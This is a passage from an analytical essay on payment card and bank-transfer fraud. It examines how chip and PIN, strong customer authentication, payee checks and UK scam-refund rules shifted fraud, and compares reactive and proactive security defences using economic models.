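The 45% also leaves out changes in fraud elsewhere. Between 2004 and 2007, counterfeit fraud abroad rose from £23.8m to £113.2m, while fraud at British cash machines fell from £74.6m to £35m. An estimate of total displacement would need to include both, with a separate benchmark for each.

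### The American migration

The United States switched to chip cards about a decade after Britain, and the card networks encouraged the switch by changing who was liable for counterfeit fraud in shops. The banks that issued the cards had generally paid for it. From October 2015, the shop had to pay if the customer's card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read it. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. The share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card spending made with a chip card at a terminal that could read chips rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

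Most American banks did not require a PIN on credit cards. Debit cards allow a rough comparison of chips with and without PINs because they can run over two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally asked for a signature but stopped in 2018. Smaller networks such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse traditionally required a PIN, though some now waive it for small purchases.

Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, calculated fraud rates for both in a briefing published in February 2025. The table gives losses in cents per $100 of in-person spending on debit cards, excluding prepaid ones.

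| Type of fraud | Network | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Signature | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit | PIN | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen | Signature | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen | PIN | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Only counterfeiting on the PIN networks was lower in 2021 than in 2015. On the signature networks, the counterfeit rate fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 and then rose back to its original level, while the lost-or-stolen rate almost tripled. We would expect this if thieves who could no longer copy cards easily began stealing them, since a stolen chip card still works when nobody asks for a PIN. But the data don't follow individual thieves, and the two kinds of network may handle different purchases. Hayashi also had to assume that the banks in the data had the same mix of in-person and remote spending as the whole industry.

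The persistence of counterfeiting is surprising because chips are so hard to copy. Part of the explanation may be "fallback", in which a criminal copies a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, the terminal fails to read the chip, and the cashier or customer swipes the stripe instead. Visa's Stephanie Ericksen described fraudsters who made five or six such payments in a row in the same shop. The Atlanta Fed blames the continued counterfeiting on the stripes that remain on American cards, but acknowledges that it can't prove this with data.

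### How Visa could report an 87% fall

According to Visa figures in American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*, counterfeit losses from September 2015 to March 2019 fell by 87% at merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals, and by 62% across all American merchants.

The 87% fall covers only merchants that had upgraded to accept chips. A criminal with a copied stripe could still use it at a shop that hadn't upgraded. If upgraded merchants had originally suffered $70 of every $100 of counterfeit losses, an 87% fall would leave them with about $9. For the total to fall by 62%, to $38, the other merchants would still have to be losing about $29 of their original $30. Chips could have sharply reduced counterfeiting at upgraded merchants while barely reducing it elsewhere.

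Even Visa's 62% fall is much larger than any in Hayashi's figures for the signature networks. Visa's total includes credit cards, while Hayashi's covers only debit cards. Some large banks put chips on their credit cards first, so credit card fraud may have fallen sooner and further. Visa's figures also end in early 2019, and part of the rise in debit card counterfeiting between 2017 and 2021 may have come later. Both sets of figures can be correct, but Hayashi concludes that explaining the debit card results would require more detailed data.

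### Who paid for the fraud

The liability rule moved losses between businesses even where fraudsters did nothing differently. Total in-person fraud on the signature debit networks rose from 10.1 cents per $100 in 2017 to 14.9 cents in 2021, but the banks' share of the cost fell from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2019 to 2021. A bank that looked only at its own losses would have thought the chips were working well. In 2021, merchants lost 7.9 cents per $100, banks 4.3 and cardholders 2.5.

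On the PIN networks, merchants' losses jumped after the rule changed. But loss rates have fallen since 2017 for both merchants and banks, and banks still pay more than merchants.

The increase for cardholders is harder to explain, because no consumer protection rule changed between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds, or that customers may have become slower to report fraud.

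Europe had used a similar rule since 2005. Anderson and Murdoch write that when a PIN had been used, European banks would often refuse a refund, arguing that the customer must have been careless or complicit. They see this as a way of moving losses onto people who could not have prevented them. These refusals also make bank losses a poor measure of total fraud.

### Did chips push American fraud online?

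American merchants had good reason to care whether chips were driving fraud onto the internet. They had paid for new terminals, and they generally bear the loss when someone uses a stolen card number online.

American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* covered an industry conference where the two sides argued about it. Ericksen said online fraud was growing in dollars but not as a percentage of sales, and Mastercard's Melanie Gluck had not seen many spikes. Mark Horwedel of the Merchant Advisory Group, which represents retailers, agreed that the growth of online shopping was part of the explanation, but argued that fraudsters were also turning to the easiest target left.

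One popular piece of evidence for the merchants' side is weak. In surveys for the Pulse network, the card-not-present share of debit card fraud cases rose from 44% in 2018 to 70% in 2019. But that share would also rise if online fraud stayed the same and other fraud fell. For example, if there were 44 online cases and 56 others, and the others fell to 19, the online share would rise to 70%.

Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that the card-not-present fraud rate on the signature debit networks rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before most shops could read chips. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years. On the PIN networks, the rate rose by more than 6 cents before 2015 and by less than 3 cents in the two years after. If chips had driven large numbers of fraudsters online, the increase should have sped up after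 2015, but it slowed on both types of network.

The merchants' best evidence is a set of Federal Reserve figures that include credit cards, reported by King (2019) in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*. Between 2015 and 2016, the in-person fraud rate fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100, while the remote rate rose from 15.5 to 18.7. Displacement would produce this pattern. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Ericksen's claim, unless "sales" meant all sales, not just remote ones. But a change over a single year doesn't show whether the shift was new or continued an existing trend, and the debit rates had been rising for years.

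Hayashi offers two reasons why the United States avoided the surge other countries had. In-person fraud remained fairly easy without PINs, so fraudsters had less reason to move online. American online shops were also better defended in 2015 than European ones had been in the early 2000s, when there was too little online shopping to justify much investment in security.

Chips can't explain the rise in online fraud before 2015, unless fraudsters moved online years before they had to. Chips may well have added to online fraud afterwards, particularly for credit cards, but probably by less than many people expected.

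The other dispute was over PINs. Horwedel accused Visa of promoting signatures to protect its members' fee income. Ericksen replied that thieves can steal PINs, and that predictive analytics now work better. The law professors James Cooper and Todd Zywicki, whose work the Mercatus Center summarizes, argue that requiring PINs would probably cost society more than it saved. Lost-or-stolen fraud on the signature networks rose by about 3 cents per $100, which is large relative to the old rate. But a shop could lose more than that if a PIN requirement put off even a few honest customers.

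### Fuel pumps and Australian cash machines

Neither Visa's figures nor Hayashi's separate fuel from other purchases, so they can't show how much counterfeiting moved to fuel pumps. Pumps could have provided a useful test. They are expensive to replace, so the card networks moved the liability deadline for them from October 2017 to October 2020. For several years, a criminal with a copied stripe could expect to find more pumps than shops that still accepted it. Pumps were also a good place to steal stripes. In 2010, Las Vegas police arrested a suspect accused of fitting pumps with devices that captured data from more than 13,000 cards.

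Australia had a similar delay with cash machines, and its data is better. Shops there became liable in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines didn't have to read chips until the end of 2016. Counterfeit fraud increased after the shops' deadlines, then fell in 2017 to its lowest level since the migration began. King attributes the increase to the cash machines that still accepted stripes. Card-not-present fraud in Australia also rose sharply in 2014, and by 2017 it made up 85% of all card fraud.

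### Where card fraud stands now

Card counterfeiting has almost disappeared in Britain. It cost £4.7m in 2025, less than 1% of card fraud and 97% below its 2008 peak. Card-not-present fraud cost £423.5m, or 71% of the total. Its average loss per case has fallen from £300 in 2016 to £132, but the number of cases has more than doubled to 3.2 million, partly because criminals trick customers into giving away their one-time passcodes.

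Some of the PIN's benefit has worn off. Fraud on lost or stolen cards is back near its 2004 level in cash terms, and contactless payments, which usually need no PIN, account for £46.8m of the £86.3m stolen in face-to-face purchases at British shops. That £86.3m total is still far less than the £219m stolen this way in 2004, even before allowing for inflation.

Britain's total card fraud losses are higher in pounds than they were before chip and PIN, but much lower relative to spending. UK Finance puts them at 5.7p per £100 spent in 2025, compared with about 14p in 2004. Chips weren't the only cause of this relative drop, since banks and shops also improved their online checks.

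The evidence for the United States is less clear because the Federal Reserve data Hayashi used end in 2021. That year, counterfeit fraud on the signature debit networks cost 9.1 cents per $100, compared with about 0.1 cents on cards in France and Australia. Online fraud seems to have kept growing. In the Pulse surveys, the average rate among participating banks rose from 26.1 cents per $100 in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023. But that average weights small and large banks equally, so it may overstate the national increase.

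## Where did fraud go when banks tightened checks on online payments?

Chips made cards hard to copy, but a thief could still shop online with a stolen card number. Since 2020, British banks have added defences to remote payments. They ask customers to approve online card purchases, check that the name on a transfer matches the account holder's, and refund many people tricked into sending money to criminals.

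British statistics divide payment fraud into two kinds. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's consent. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim is tricked into sending the money, perhaps to someone posing as the bank or selling a car that doesn't exist.

### Approving a card payment

Strong customer authentication began as an EU rule, and Britain kept it after Brexit. Before an electronic payment goes through, the bank must normally check two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), something the customer has (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). For an online purchase, the bank typically texts the customer a one-time passcode or asks for approval in its app. The deadline for applying the rule to online card payments was the end of 2020 in the EU and March 2022 in Britain.

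A thief who has only the card number can't pass this check, but may find a payment that skips it. Banks can waive the check for small purchases and for ones they judge low-risk, and the rule doesn't cover phone and mail orders. The thief can also call the cardholder, pretend to be the bank and ask for the code. UK Finance describes criminals using these codes to register stolen cards in digital wallets. A wallet is more useful to the thief than a single purchase because it is on the thief's own phone, where their fingerprint can approve later payments. If the bank uses approval in an app instead of a code, a caller can still persuade the victim to approve the request.

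All of this is evasion, since the thief is still using a stolen card. Criminals seem to have taken some time to learn it. Card-not-present cases fell by 12% between 2021 and 2023, as the rule took full effect in Britain, then rose by 33% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. But the series doesn't separate payments that passed the check from payments that skipped it, so it doesn't show whether stolen codes caused the rebound.

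### Matching the name to the account

British banks used to send a transfer to whatever account number the customer typed, ignoring the name. Under Confirmation of Payee, which large British banks introduced in 2020, the sending bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches and warns the customer if it doesn't. The customer can still go ahead. Euro-area banks had to offer a similar check from October 2025.

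The check makes it harder to redirect a payment. A criminal who breaks into a solicitor's email can tell a house buyer that the firm has changed banks, but the check can show that the new account isn't in the solicitor's name. The check does little to help someone who pays a stranger for a phone that never arrives, because the account belongs to the person the buyer meant to pay. UK Finance calls this "malicious payee" fraud, which includes purchase, investment and romance scams, as well as advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays a deposit or fee to release a larger sum.

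| APP losses, £m | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payments | 284 | 198 | 139 |
| Malicious payees | 299 | 262 | 437 |

Between 2021 and 2025, losses to redirection fell by £145m and losses to malicious payees rose by £138m. Although these amounts nearly match, displaced redirection can explain only part of the rise in malicious-payee losses after 2023, unless the criminals who switched also began stealing far more. Both kinds of loss fell until 2023, and malicious-payee losses then rose by about £175m, three times the further fall in redirection losses.

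The dates are also uncertain. Victims of investment scams can take years to realize they have been defrauded, and UK Finance counts the loss only once a bank has confirmed the fraud.

### Refunding the victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of APP fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, describes the terms. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse to refund customers who were not cautious enough.

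The maximum refund is £85,000. The regulator had planned a £415,000 limit but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of refundable claims.

The refund rule works by giving banks a reason to block a larger share of scams, since the criminal keeps the money whether or not the victim is refunded. Banks that had signed an earlier voluntary code already refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, so the rule changed less for them when their own customers sent the money. But receiving banks had generally paid nothing when a criminal collected money through one of their accounts.

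This new incentive applies only to payments the rule covers. These are transfers that individuals, very small businesses and charities make through Faster Payments, the usual system for British transfers, or CHAPS, a system for large ones. The rule leaves out card payments, international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. The consumer group Which? notes that it also leaves out transfers within one bank. A criminal who finds Faster Payments better guarded can therefore ask the victim to pay another way.

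### What happened to total losses

The table shows UK Finance's current figures. Losses are before refunds.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses, £m | 784 | 730 | 727 | 709 | 744 | 703 |
| APP losses, £m | 421 | 583 | 485 | 460 | 484 | 576 |
| Total losses, £m | 1,205 | 1,314 | 1,212 | 1,168 | 1,228 | 1,280 |
| Unauthorised cases, millions | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.73 | 3.44 | 3.81 |
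| APP cases, thousands | 155 | 196 | 207 | 232 | 231 | 248 |

In 2025, APP losses rose by 19%. Unauthorised losses fell by 5%, although the number of cases rose by 11%.

The first figures for 2024 showed APP cases falling by 20% and card-not-present cases rising by 22%, which looked like a return to stolen cards in the year the refund rule came in. UK Finance's revised series shows APP cases falling by less than 1%, so there was no 20% fall for the refund rule to explain.

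In the first half of 2026, UK APP losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316m, and the number of APP cases rose 25%. Unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5m, and cases fell 17% to 1.64 million (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026).

These comparisons make the rise in APP fraud look more recent than it was. UK Finance reported APP losses of £257.5m for the first half of 2025, which leaves about £319m for the second half. Losses therefore jumped in the second half of 2025 and then stayed roughly level.

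### From stealing details to persuading victims

Many people in the industry believe that better security has pushed criminals from hacking systems to manipulating people. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells software for detecting such manipulation, makes this argument in a UK Finance press release. The totals fit this argument, since unauthorised losses fell by £80m between 2020 and 2025 while APP losses rose by £156m.

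But attempted unauthorised fraud rose by 22%, from about £1.96bn in 2023 to about £2.38bn in 2025, when it should have fallen if criminals were abandoning stolen details. These totals add losses to UK Finance's figures for the value of unauthorised fraud that banks stopped. They are rough, because banks may count several tries on the same card.

The argument works better for break-ins to online, phone and mobile bank accounts, where attempts fell from £565m in 2021 to £345m in 2025 and losses fell from £200m to £104m. However, the whole drop in attempts came in 2022, when APP losses also fell by almost £100m. If criminals moved from break-ins to APP fraud, they had little immediate success.

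Newer figures also suggest that stolen details remain useful to fraudsters. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for a first half. Identity fraud and account takeover drove the increase.

The two official categories also hide part of any shift to persuasion, because card thieves can start manipulating victims and still be counted under card fraud. When a criminal talks a victim into revealing a passcode and then uses it, the payment counts as unauthorised, even though the manipulation is much like that in APP fraud.

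APP fraud may have grown for reasons unrelated to better security elsewhere. People make more payments on their phones, and the prospect of a refund might encourage more victims to report fraud, although Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour had affected reported levels.

Another possible reason is more scam advertising, but the available figures offer little support for it. UK Finance, which wants technology companies to help pay for fraud prevention, stresses that 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online, but that was down from 78% in 2022. Applying these percentages to the national totals gives about 162,000 online cases in 2022 and 164,000 in 2025, so almost all the growth was in cases that began elsewhere or whose origin the banks couldn't establish. Online platforms may still have contributed to the growth, because the percentages come from a subset of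 cases and some cases of unknown origin may have started with an advert.

Better data could separate these explanations. Measuring fraud per million payments would account for the growth in payments, and using figures from the same group of banks, with unchanged definitions, would reduce distortion from changes in reporting. If a platform tightened its advertising checks in one country before others, researchers could see whether scams fell there first.

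Investigators could check whether the same criminals had switched from hacking customers to tricking them by following the "mule" accounts that collect stolen money. If accounts that used to receive money from hacked customers began receiving it from tricked ones, that would be strong evidence of a switch.

### Towards smaller payments

UK Finance thinks card criminals now steal smaller sums from more people. The average unauthorised loss fell from £260 per case in 2023 to £184 in 2025. UK Finance says passcodes have helped reduce the average loss for card-not-present fraud, but passcodes can't explain most of the long-term decline. About two-thirds of the fall between 2016 and 2025 had happened by 2020, before Britain fully enforced the rule, and the average barely changed between 2021 and 2023.

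UK Finance counts each defrauded card as one case, so the average loss per case can fall even if fraudulent purchases stay the same size. For example, if a bank blocks a card after two fraudulent purchases instead of four, the loss per case halves. Honest customers may also be making smaller card purchases, which would make large fraudulent ones easier to spot.

Data on the size of each fraudulent payment would help settle this, especially if banks recorded which ones were made without a passcode. If criminals were trying to use the exemption for small purchases, fraudulent payments should cluster just below its limit, like the cash deposits just under $10,000.

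The trend may already have reversed. Based on figures for the first half of 2026, the average unauthorised loss was about £209, up from roughly £177 a year earlier.

The average loss per case of APP fraud fell from £2,721 in 2020 to £2,324 in 2025, even though it rose in six of the eight types of scam. The overall average fell because purchase scams, which cost victims only £671 on average, grew from 55% of cases to 71%.

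Since 2023, the average loss per APP case has gone up. The average payment has stayed at about £1,100, but victims now make 2.1 payments per case instead of 1.8.

The evidence of smaller thefts is better in open banking, where a customer starts a bank transfer through another company's app or website. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) found that fraud affected about one payment in 4,200 in the first quarter of 2026, a higher rate than a year earlier, while the average loss fell to £676. The growth of open banking can't by itself explain the higher rate, but the rate had been unusually low in early 2025 and only returned to earlier levels.

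### Towards transfers the refund rule leaves out

If the refund rule displaced APP fraud, the fraud may have moved to international transfers and transfers within one bank. Scam payments by both routes have increased sharply in UK Finance's data.

| Route | Scam payments, 2023 | Scam payments, 2025 | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments | 409,533 | 486,050 | £380.2m | £460.9m |
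| International | 3,302 | 12,312 | £25.9m | £69.6m |
| Within one bank | 1,646 | 17,959 | £2.6m | £9.2m |

The number of scam payments between accounts at the same bank rose almost elevenfold, but the sums are small. Victims lost £9.2m this way in 2025, less than the £10.6m they lost in 2020. Part of the rise might come from app-based banks growing, since a bank with more customers is more likely to hold both the victim's account and the mule's. Banks may also have started classifying these payments differently. Monthly figures for each bank would help distinguish displacement from customer growth, because displacement should begin when a bank tightens its checks on Faster Payments, while the effect of customer growth should be gradual.

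International transfers matter more, because losses on them rose by £44m. The increase could reflect displacement, greater use of international transfers, or more scams run from abroad. Comparing the growth in scams with the growth in ordinary international transfers would help separate these explanations. A surge at banks that had just tightened their domestic checks would point to displacement.

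Sources disagree about how the refund rule affected Faster Payments. UK Finance's figures show losses rising by 21% between 2023 and 2025, but Frontier Economics found that they fell by 21% after the rule began. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. If a victim fell for an investment scam in 2023 and noticed in 2025, UK Finance therefore includes the loss in its total for 2025.

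UK Finance (2026) objected that the evaluation counts scams by payment date and so misses those that victims have yet to discover. Frontier Economics, which collected its data in December 2025, accepts that it can't assess slow-moving scams. It also says that the two sources agree when it counts by claim date and leaves out investment scams. Repeating the count in a few years, when more victims have come forward, would show whether slow-moving scams also fell.

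It is also hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every bank at once, leaving no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms that started with the highest fraud rates, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the new incentives worked. That is plausible, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve the next year anyway.

Frontier Economics estimates that domestic scams fell by £73m a year and international scams rose by £39m. If the rule caused the whole international rise, 53% of the reduction moved abroad. The total share that moved elsewhere could be higher, because the evaluation couldn't measure how much fraud moved to cryptocurrency payments. It could also be much lower if international scams would have grown anyway, or if domestic scams would have grown without the rule, since the rule would then have prevented more than £73m.

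Whether the rule has paid for itself depends largely on where the fraud went. The £73m reduction exceeds the banks' extra costs of £44m to £56m a year by £17m to £29m. Frontier Economics then adds £18m for reductions in scams that victims haven't yet reported and subtracts £39m for international scams, leaving a net result between a £4m loss and an £8m gain. The PSR acknowledges that criminals are adapting, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

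### Evidence from the rest of Europe

In a joint report in August 2024, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require strong authentication. Thieves may have taken stolen card numbers to foreign shops that don't ask for a passcode, so we can't conclude from this difference that the check prevents nine-tenths of fraud.

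Fraud losses abroad on British cards were £140.5m in 2021, £140.1m in 2022 and £134.5m in 2023, so there was no obvious move overseas after the British deadline in March 2022. This is a rough test because the figures include EU countries that already required the check, which could hide a shift to countries that didn't.

Ireland requires strong authentication but has no equivalent to Britain's refund rule, so the two countries can be compared. Irish losses to payment fraud rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180m, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). Britain's total rose by 4%. The comparison is weak because Ireland is only one small country and its figure doesn't separate APP fraud from other kinds. Still, it suggests that some of Britain's increase in APP fraud might have happened without the refund rule.

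## Is reacting to attacks worse than preparing for them?

A reactive defence is one that a fraud team changes in response to attacks it has already seen, so the team always loses some money before it writes a rule for a new pattern. A proactive defence is in place before anyone tries the attack. To build one, the team has to guess what attackers will do next, and a defence against an attack that never comes still costs money and turns away honest customers. Security experts usually recommend being proactive, and many regard reacting as an endless chase after the latest bug. But in two models published in 2009, a defender who reacts sensibly can do about as well as one who prepares, and sometimes better.

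### Letting the attacker find the weakest link

In the iterated weakest-link model of Böhme and Moore, a defender faces 25 possible attacks. Each success earns the attacker $25,000 and costs the defender the same amount. The defender expects the easiest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next easiest $16,000, and so on up to $39,000. The uncertainty σ is the standard deviation of the true costs around these estimates, in thousands of dollars. If σ is 4, about two-thirds of the true costs lie within $4,000 of their estimates.

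The attacker knows the true costs. In each round, the attacker picks the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, and goes ahead if it costs less than $25,000. The defender now knows that this attack is profitable and can block it from the next round onwards. Defences also get in one another's way, so each costs more than the one before. On the formula in Woods and Simpson (2018), *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*, k defences cost, in thousands of dollars per round,

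0.95·k + 0.05·k²

Suppose σ is 4 and the defender starts by blocking the seven attacks that look cheapest. The true costs below are invented, and each of the 13 attacks that are neither listed nor blocked costs more than $25,000.

| Attack | Expected cost | True cost | When the attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | $22,000 | $26,000 | Never |
| 9th | $23,000 | $24,000 | Round 3 |
| 10th | $24,000 | $21,000 | Round 1 |
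| 11th | $25,000 | $27,000 | Never |
| 12th | $26,000 | $23,000 | Round 2 |

The defender blocks each attack after the attacker uses it, and from round 4 no attack is profitable. Over 25 rounds, the defender spends $351,500 on defences and loses $75,000 to attacks, for a total of $426,500. Blocking the first 12 attacks from the start would prevent every loss but cost $465,000, partly because the defender would pay in every round to block the 8th and 11th attacks, which are never profitable. A defender who blocked the first 11 and then changed nothing would lose $25,000 to the 12th in every round.

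Böhme and Moore calculated the best strategy for a defender who must choose once and for one who can adjust later. The return is the loss prevented minus the spending, as a percentage of the spending. The last column is calculated from their other figures.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Can adjust? | Defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending | Net saving per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
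| 0 | Yes or no | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | $8,500 |
| 1 | No | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | $5,800 |
| 1 | Yes | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% | $8,100 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 100% | – | $0 |
| 4 | Yes | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% | $5,500 |
| 8 | No | 0 | 100% | – | $0 |
| 8 | Yes | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% | $2,700 |

When there is no uncertainty, preparing is best. Ten attacks would each cost the attacker less than $25,000 and an eleventh would cost exactly that, so the defender blocks all 11. Blocking only nine would waste money, because the attacker would use the tenth.

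At an uncertainty of 4, a defender who can't adjust gives up on defending. Even with 11 defences, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of the other 14 attacks is profitable. The defences would cost $16,500 and prevent an average loss of only about $5,100 per round. Adding more doesn't help, because their cost rises too quickly.

A defender who can adjust starts with seven defences and suffers an average of about four attacks in 25 rounds. The defender adds a defence after each attack and ends up with about 11, the same number as under certainty, but has let the attacker show which ones are necessary. At an uncertainty of 8, the defender starts with three defences and adds about eight.

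Böhme and Moore therefore argue that some breaches are a side effect of a sensible strategy, not a sign of incompetence. They apply this to chip and PIN, where British banks didn't foresee how quickly fraudsters would adapt. If the banks couldn't have known which of many gaps criminals would use, it may have been reasonable to close some later.

### When changing a defence is expensive

So far, the defender could add a defence at any time without paying extra for the change, but Böhme and Moore also consider a case where every change has a cost the defender can't recover. At moderate uncertainty, this cost leads a defender who can adjust to start with more defences, since installing several together is cheaper than paying for a change after each attack. If the cost is very high, the defender may do better to leave a known weakness open and accept the losses.

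A simpler calculation for a single attack shows how the trade-off works. Let q be the probability that fraudsters will use the attack, c the monthly cost of the defence, T the number of months the team is planning for, L the loss before the team responds, and F the extra cost of making a change later. Preparing costs c·T. Waiting costs nothing if the attack never comes. If it comes in the first month, the team pays L and F, then c for the remaining months. Preparing is therefore cheaper when

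q > c·T / (L + F + c·(T − 1))

Suppose a rule against refund fraud would cost $1,000 a month in lost sales, the team plans for a year, and the first wave of fraud would cost $10,000. If adding the rule after the fraud starts costs nothing extra, the team should add it in advance when the probability of the fraud is above 57%. If adding it late would require $9,000 of emergency software work, that threshold falls to 40%.

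This depends on the team avoiding the $9,000 by acting early. If the software costs $9,000 whenever the team buys it, the threshold rises to 70%, because a team that waits might never have to buy it. A cost that can't be recovered is therefore a reason to prepare only if preparing reduces it.

### Moving a budget gradually

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) looks at how a security manager should divide a fixed budget. It represents a system as a graph and an attack as a path of steps through it. At the gift-card shop, one path might lead from a stolen password to a hijacked account to a gift-card order. Attackers earn a reward for each point they reach.

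If the defender spends d on a step, using that step costs the attacker d/w, where w is the step's "attack surface", a measure of how hard it is to defend. A step with twice the attack surface needs twice the spending to impose the same cost. The attacker's profit is the rewards along the path minus the cost of its steps.

The defender begins without knowing any of the steps or rewards, and discovers a step only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, Barth and colleagues' algorithm gives every known step a weight of

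β^(−n/w)

where n is the number of past attacks that used the step and β is a number between 0 and 1. Each step gets a share of the budget in proportion to its weight. Steps that nobody has attacked get nothing.

The lower β is, the more strongly the defender reacts to attacks. Suppose two steps each have an attack surface of 1, and one has been attacked three times and the other once. If β is 0.8, the first gets 61% of the budget and the second gets 39%. If β is 0.1, the first gets 99%. The algorithm moves β closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so each new attack has less influence on the allocation.

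Barth and colleagues compare this with the best fixed defence, meaning the best allocation that someone who knew every step and every future attack could choose, without being allowed to change it later. Let B be the budget, N the number of steps, T the number of attacks and a the average of 1/w. The attacker's average profit per attack can exceed what it would have been against the best fixed defence by at most

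B·√(ln N / (2T)) + B·(ln N + a)/T

For 20 steps with an attack surface of 1, this comes to about 0.47 of the budget after 20 attacks and 0.11 after 200. The guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks, even if the attacker sees the current allocation before choosing a path.

The guarantee is weak at first. In this example, the whole budget can add at most B to the cost of an attack, so a gap of 0.47·B from the best defence is large. If each attack uses one step and attackers spread evenly over all 20, even the best fixed defence adds only 0.05·B to the average cost of an attack. The bound doesn't fall to that level until after about 750 attacks. However, the formula describes the worst case, and the algorithm may learn much faster when attackers concentrate on a few steps.

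Reacting can also beat preparing when the defender knows little about what attackers want. Suppose 20 attacks look equally dangerous but only one leads to anything valuable. A defender who prepares would probably split the budget evenly and spend only 5% on the attack that matters. A defender who reacts will soon notice which one attackers keep using.

### Overreacting to the last attack

The defender must move the budget gradually. Suppose there are two ways to attack a shop, and the defender's whole budget can add $100 to the cost of one or $50 to the cost of each. A defender who always puts everything on the last attack leaves the other one open, so a fraudster who alternates between the two never pays any added cost. A fixed even split would have cost the fraudster $50 every time.

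Barth and colleagues' algorithm does far better against this fraudster. The first two attacks are free because the defender hasn't seen them before. The third costs $50, the fourth about $39, the fifth $50 and the sixth about $40, and the gap between alternate attacks then gradually closes. Over 100 attacks, the fraudster pays about $4,700, compared with $5,000 under the even split.

No reactive defence can always match the best fixed one. If the fraudster tosses a coin to choose between two attacks, past attacks don't help predict the next one. A defender who spends the whole budget then costs the fraudster an average of $50 per attack, or $5,000 over 100 attacks. But one of the two attacks will typically come up about 54 times by chance, and a defender who knew in advance which one could have spent the whole budget against it and cost the fraudster $5,400.

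Barth and colleagues advise security managers to consider all past attacks but give older ones less weight, though their algorithm counts every attack equally.

### How well do the models fit a fraud rule?

Barth and colleagues assume that each extra dollar the defender spends on a step makes it slightly more expensive for the attacker but never closes it. They deliberately leave out all-or-nothing decisions, such as a fraud rule that refuses gift-card orders above $200. They acknowledge that their assumption doesn't suit "patch-by-patch" defence, in which the defender fixes one weakness at a time.

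The model fits decisions about dividing investigators' time better. A manager can move ten hours a week from gift-card orders to refund claims and see whether refund fraud becomes harder to get away with. Even then, the budget has to be easy to move, which it may not be if account takeovers need specialist investigators or the shop has signed a three-year contract for card-checking software.

In the model, the defender also sees each attack immediately, whereas a shop may wait weeks for a cardholder to dispute a payment. The relevant count is therefore the number of times the team can learn and respond, not the number of fraudulent orders. If the team reviews its allocation once a week, 200 rounds take nearly four years.

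Reacting also works well only if no single attack is catastrophic, because the defender must survive an attack to use what it learned. A large shop can survive a $200 fraudulent order, but a small payment company might not survive a flaw that lets criminals empty thousands of accounts overnight, so it should look for such flaws before launch.

Whether a loss is catastrophic also depends on who bears it. A bank may treat a stolen pension as one of thousands of fraud cases that will improve its defences, but those improvements come too late for the pensioner. Böhme and Moore's model counts only the defender's costs, and they point out that if insecurity also harms other people, waiting can be the cheapest choice for a company and still be bad for society.

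Their model does deal with individual defences, so it resembles a series of fraud rules more closely. But it assumes that a defence always works against the attack it covers, and fraudsters can get around the gift-card rule by placing $190 orders. The team should therefore define the attack broadly, as using stolen cards to buy gift cards, and count it as blocked only once the obvious variations are no longer profitable. Imperfect defences make preparing less reliable too, because an attacker needs only one to fail. If each of 11 defences independently has a 5% chance of failing, there is a 43% chance that at least one fails.

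The attacks are also independent in the model, so finding that one is profitable reveals nothing about the others. In practice, a wave of hijacked loyalty accounts may reveal that criminals have a list of customers' passwords, which they could also use to order goods. A team that investigates the first fraud properly can block the second before it happens, which makes reacting more useful than it is in the model.

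On the other hand, the true cost of each attack never changes in the model, so the problem is solved permanently once the defender has blocked every profitable attack. In reality, attackers get new tools and sellers launch new products, so an attack that was too expensive last year may be profitable today, and the team will have learned nothing about that attack from past losses.

### Learning more from each attack

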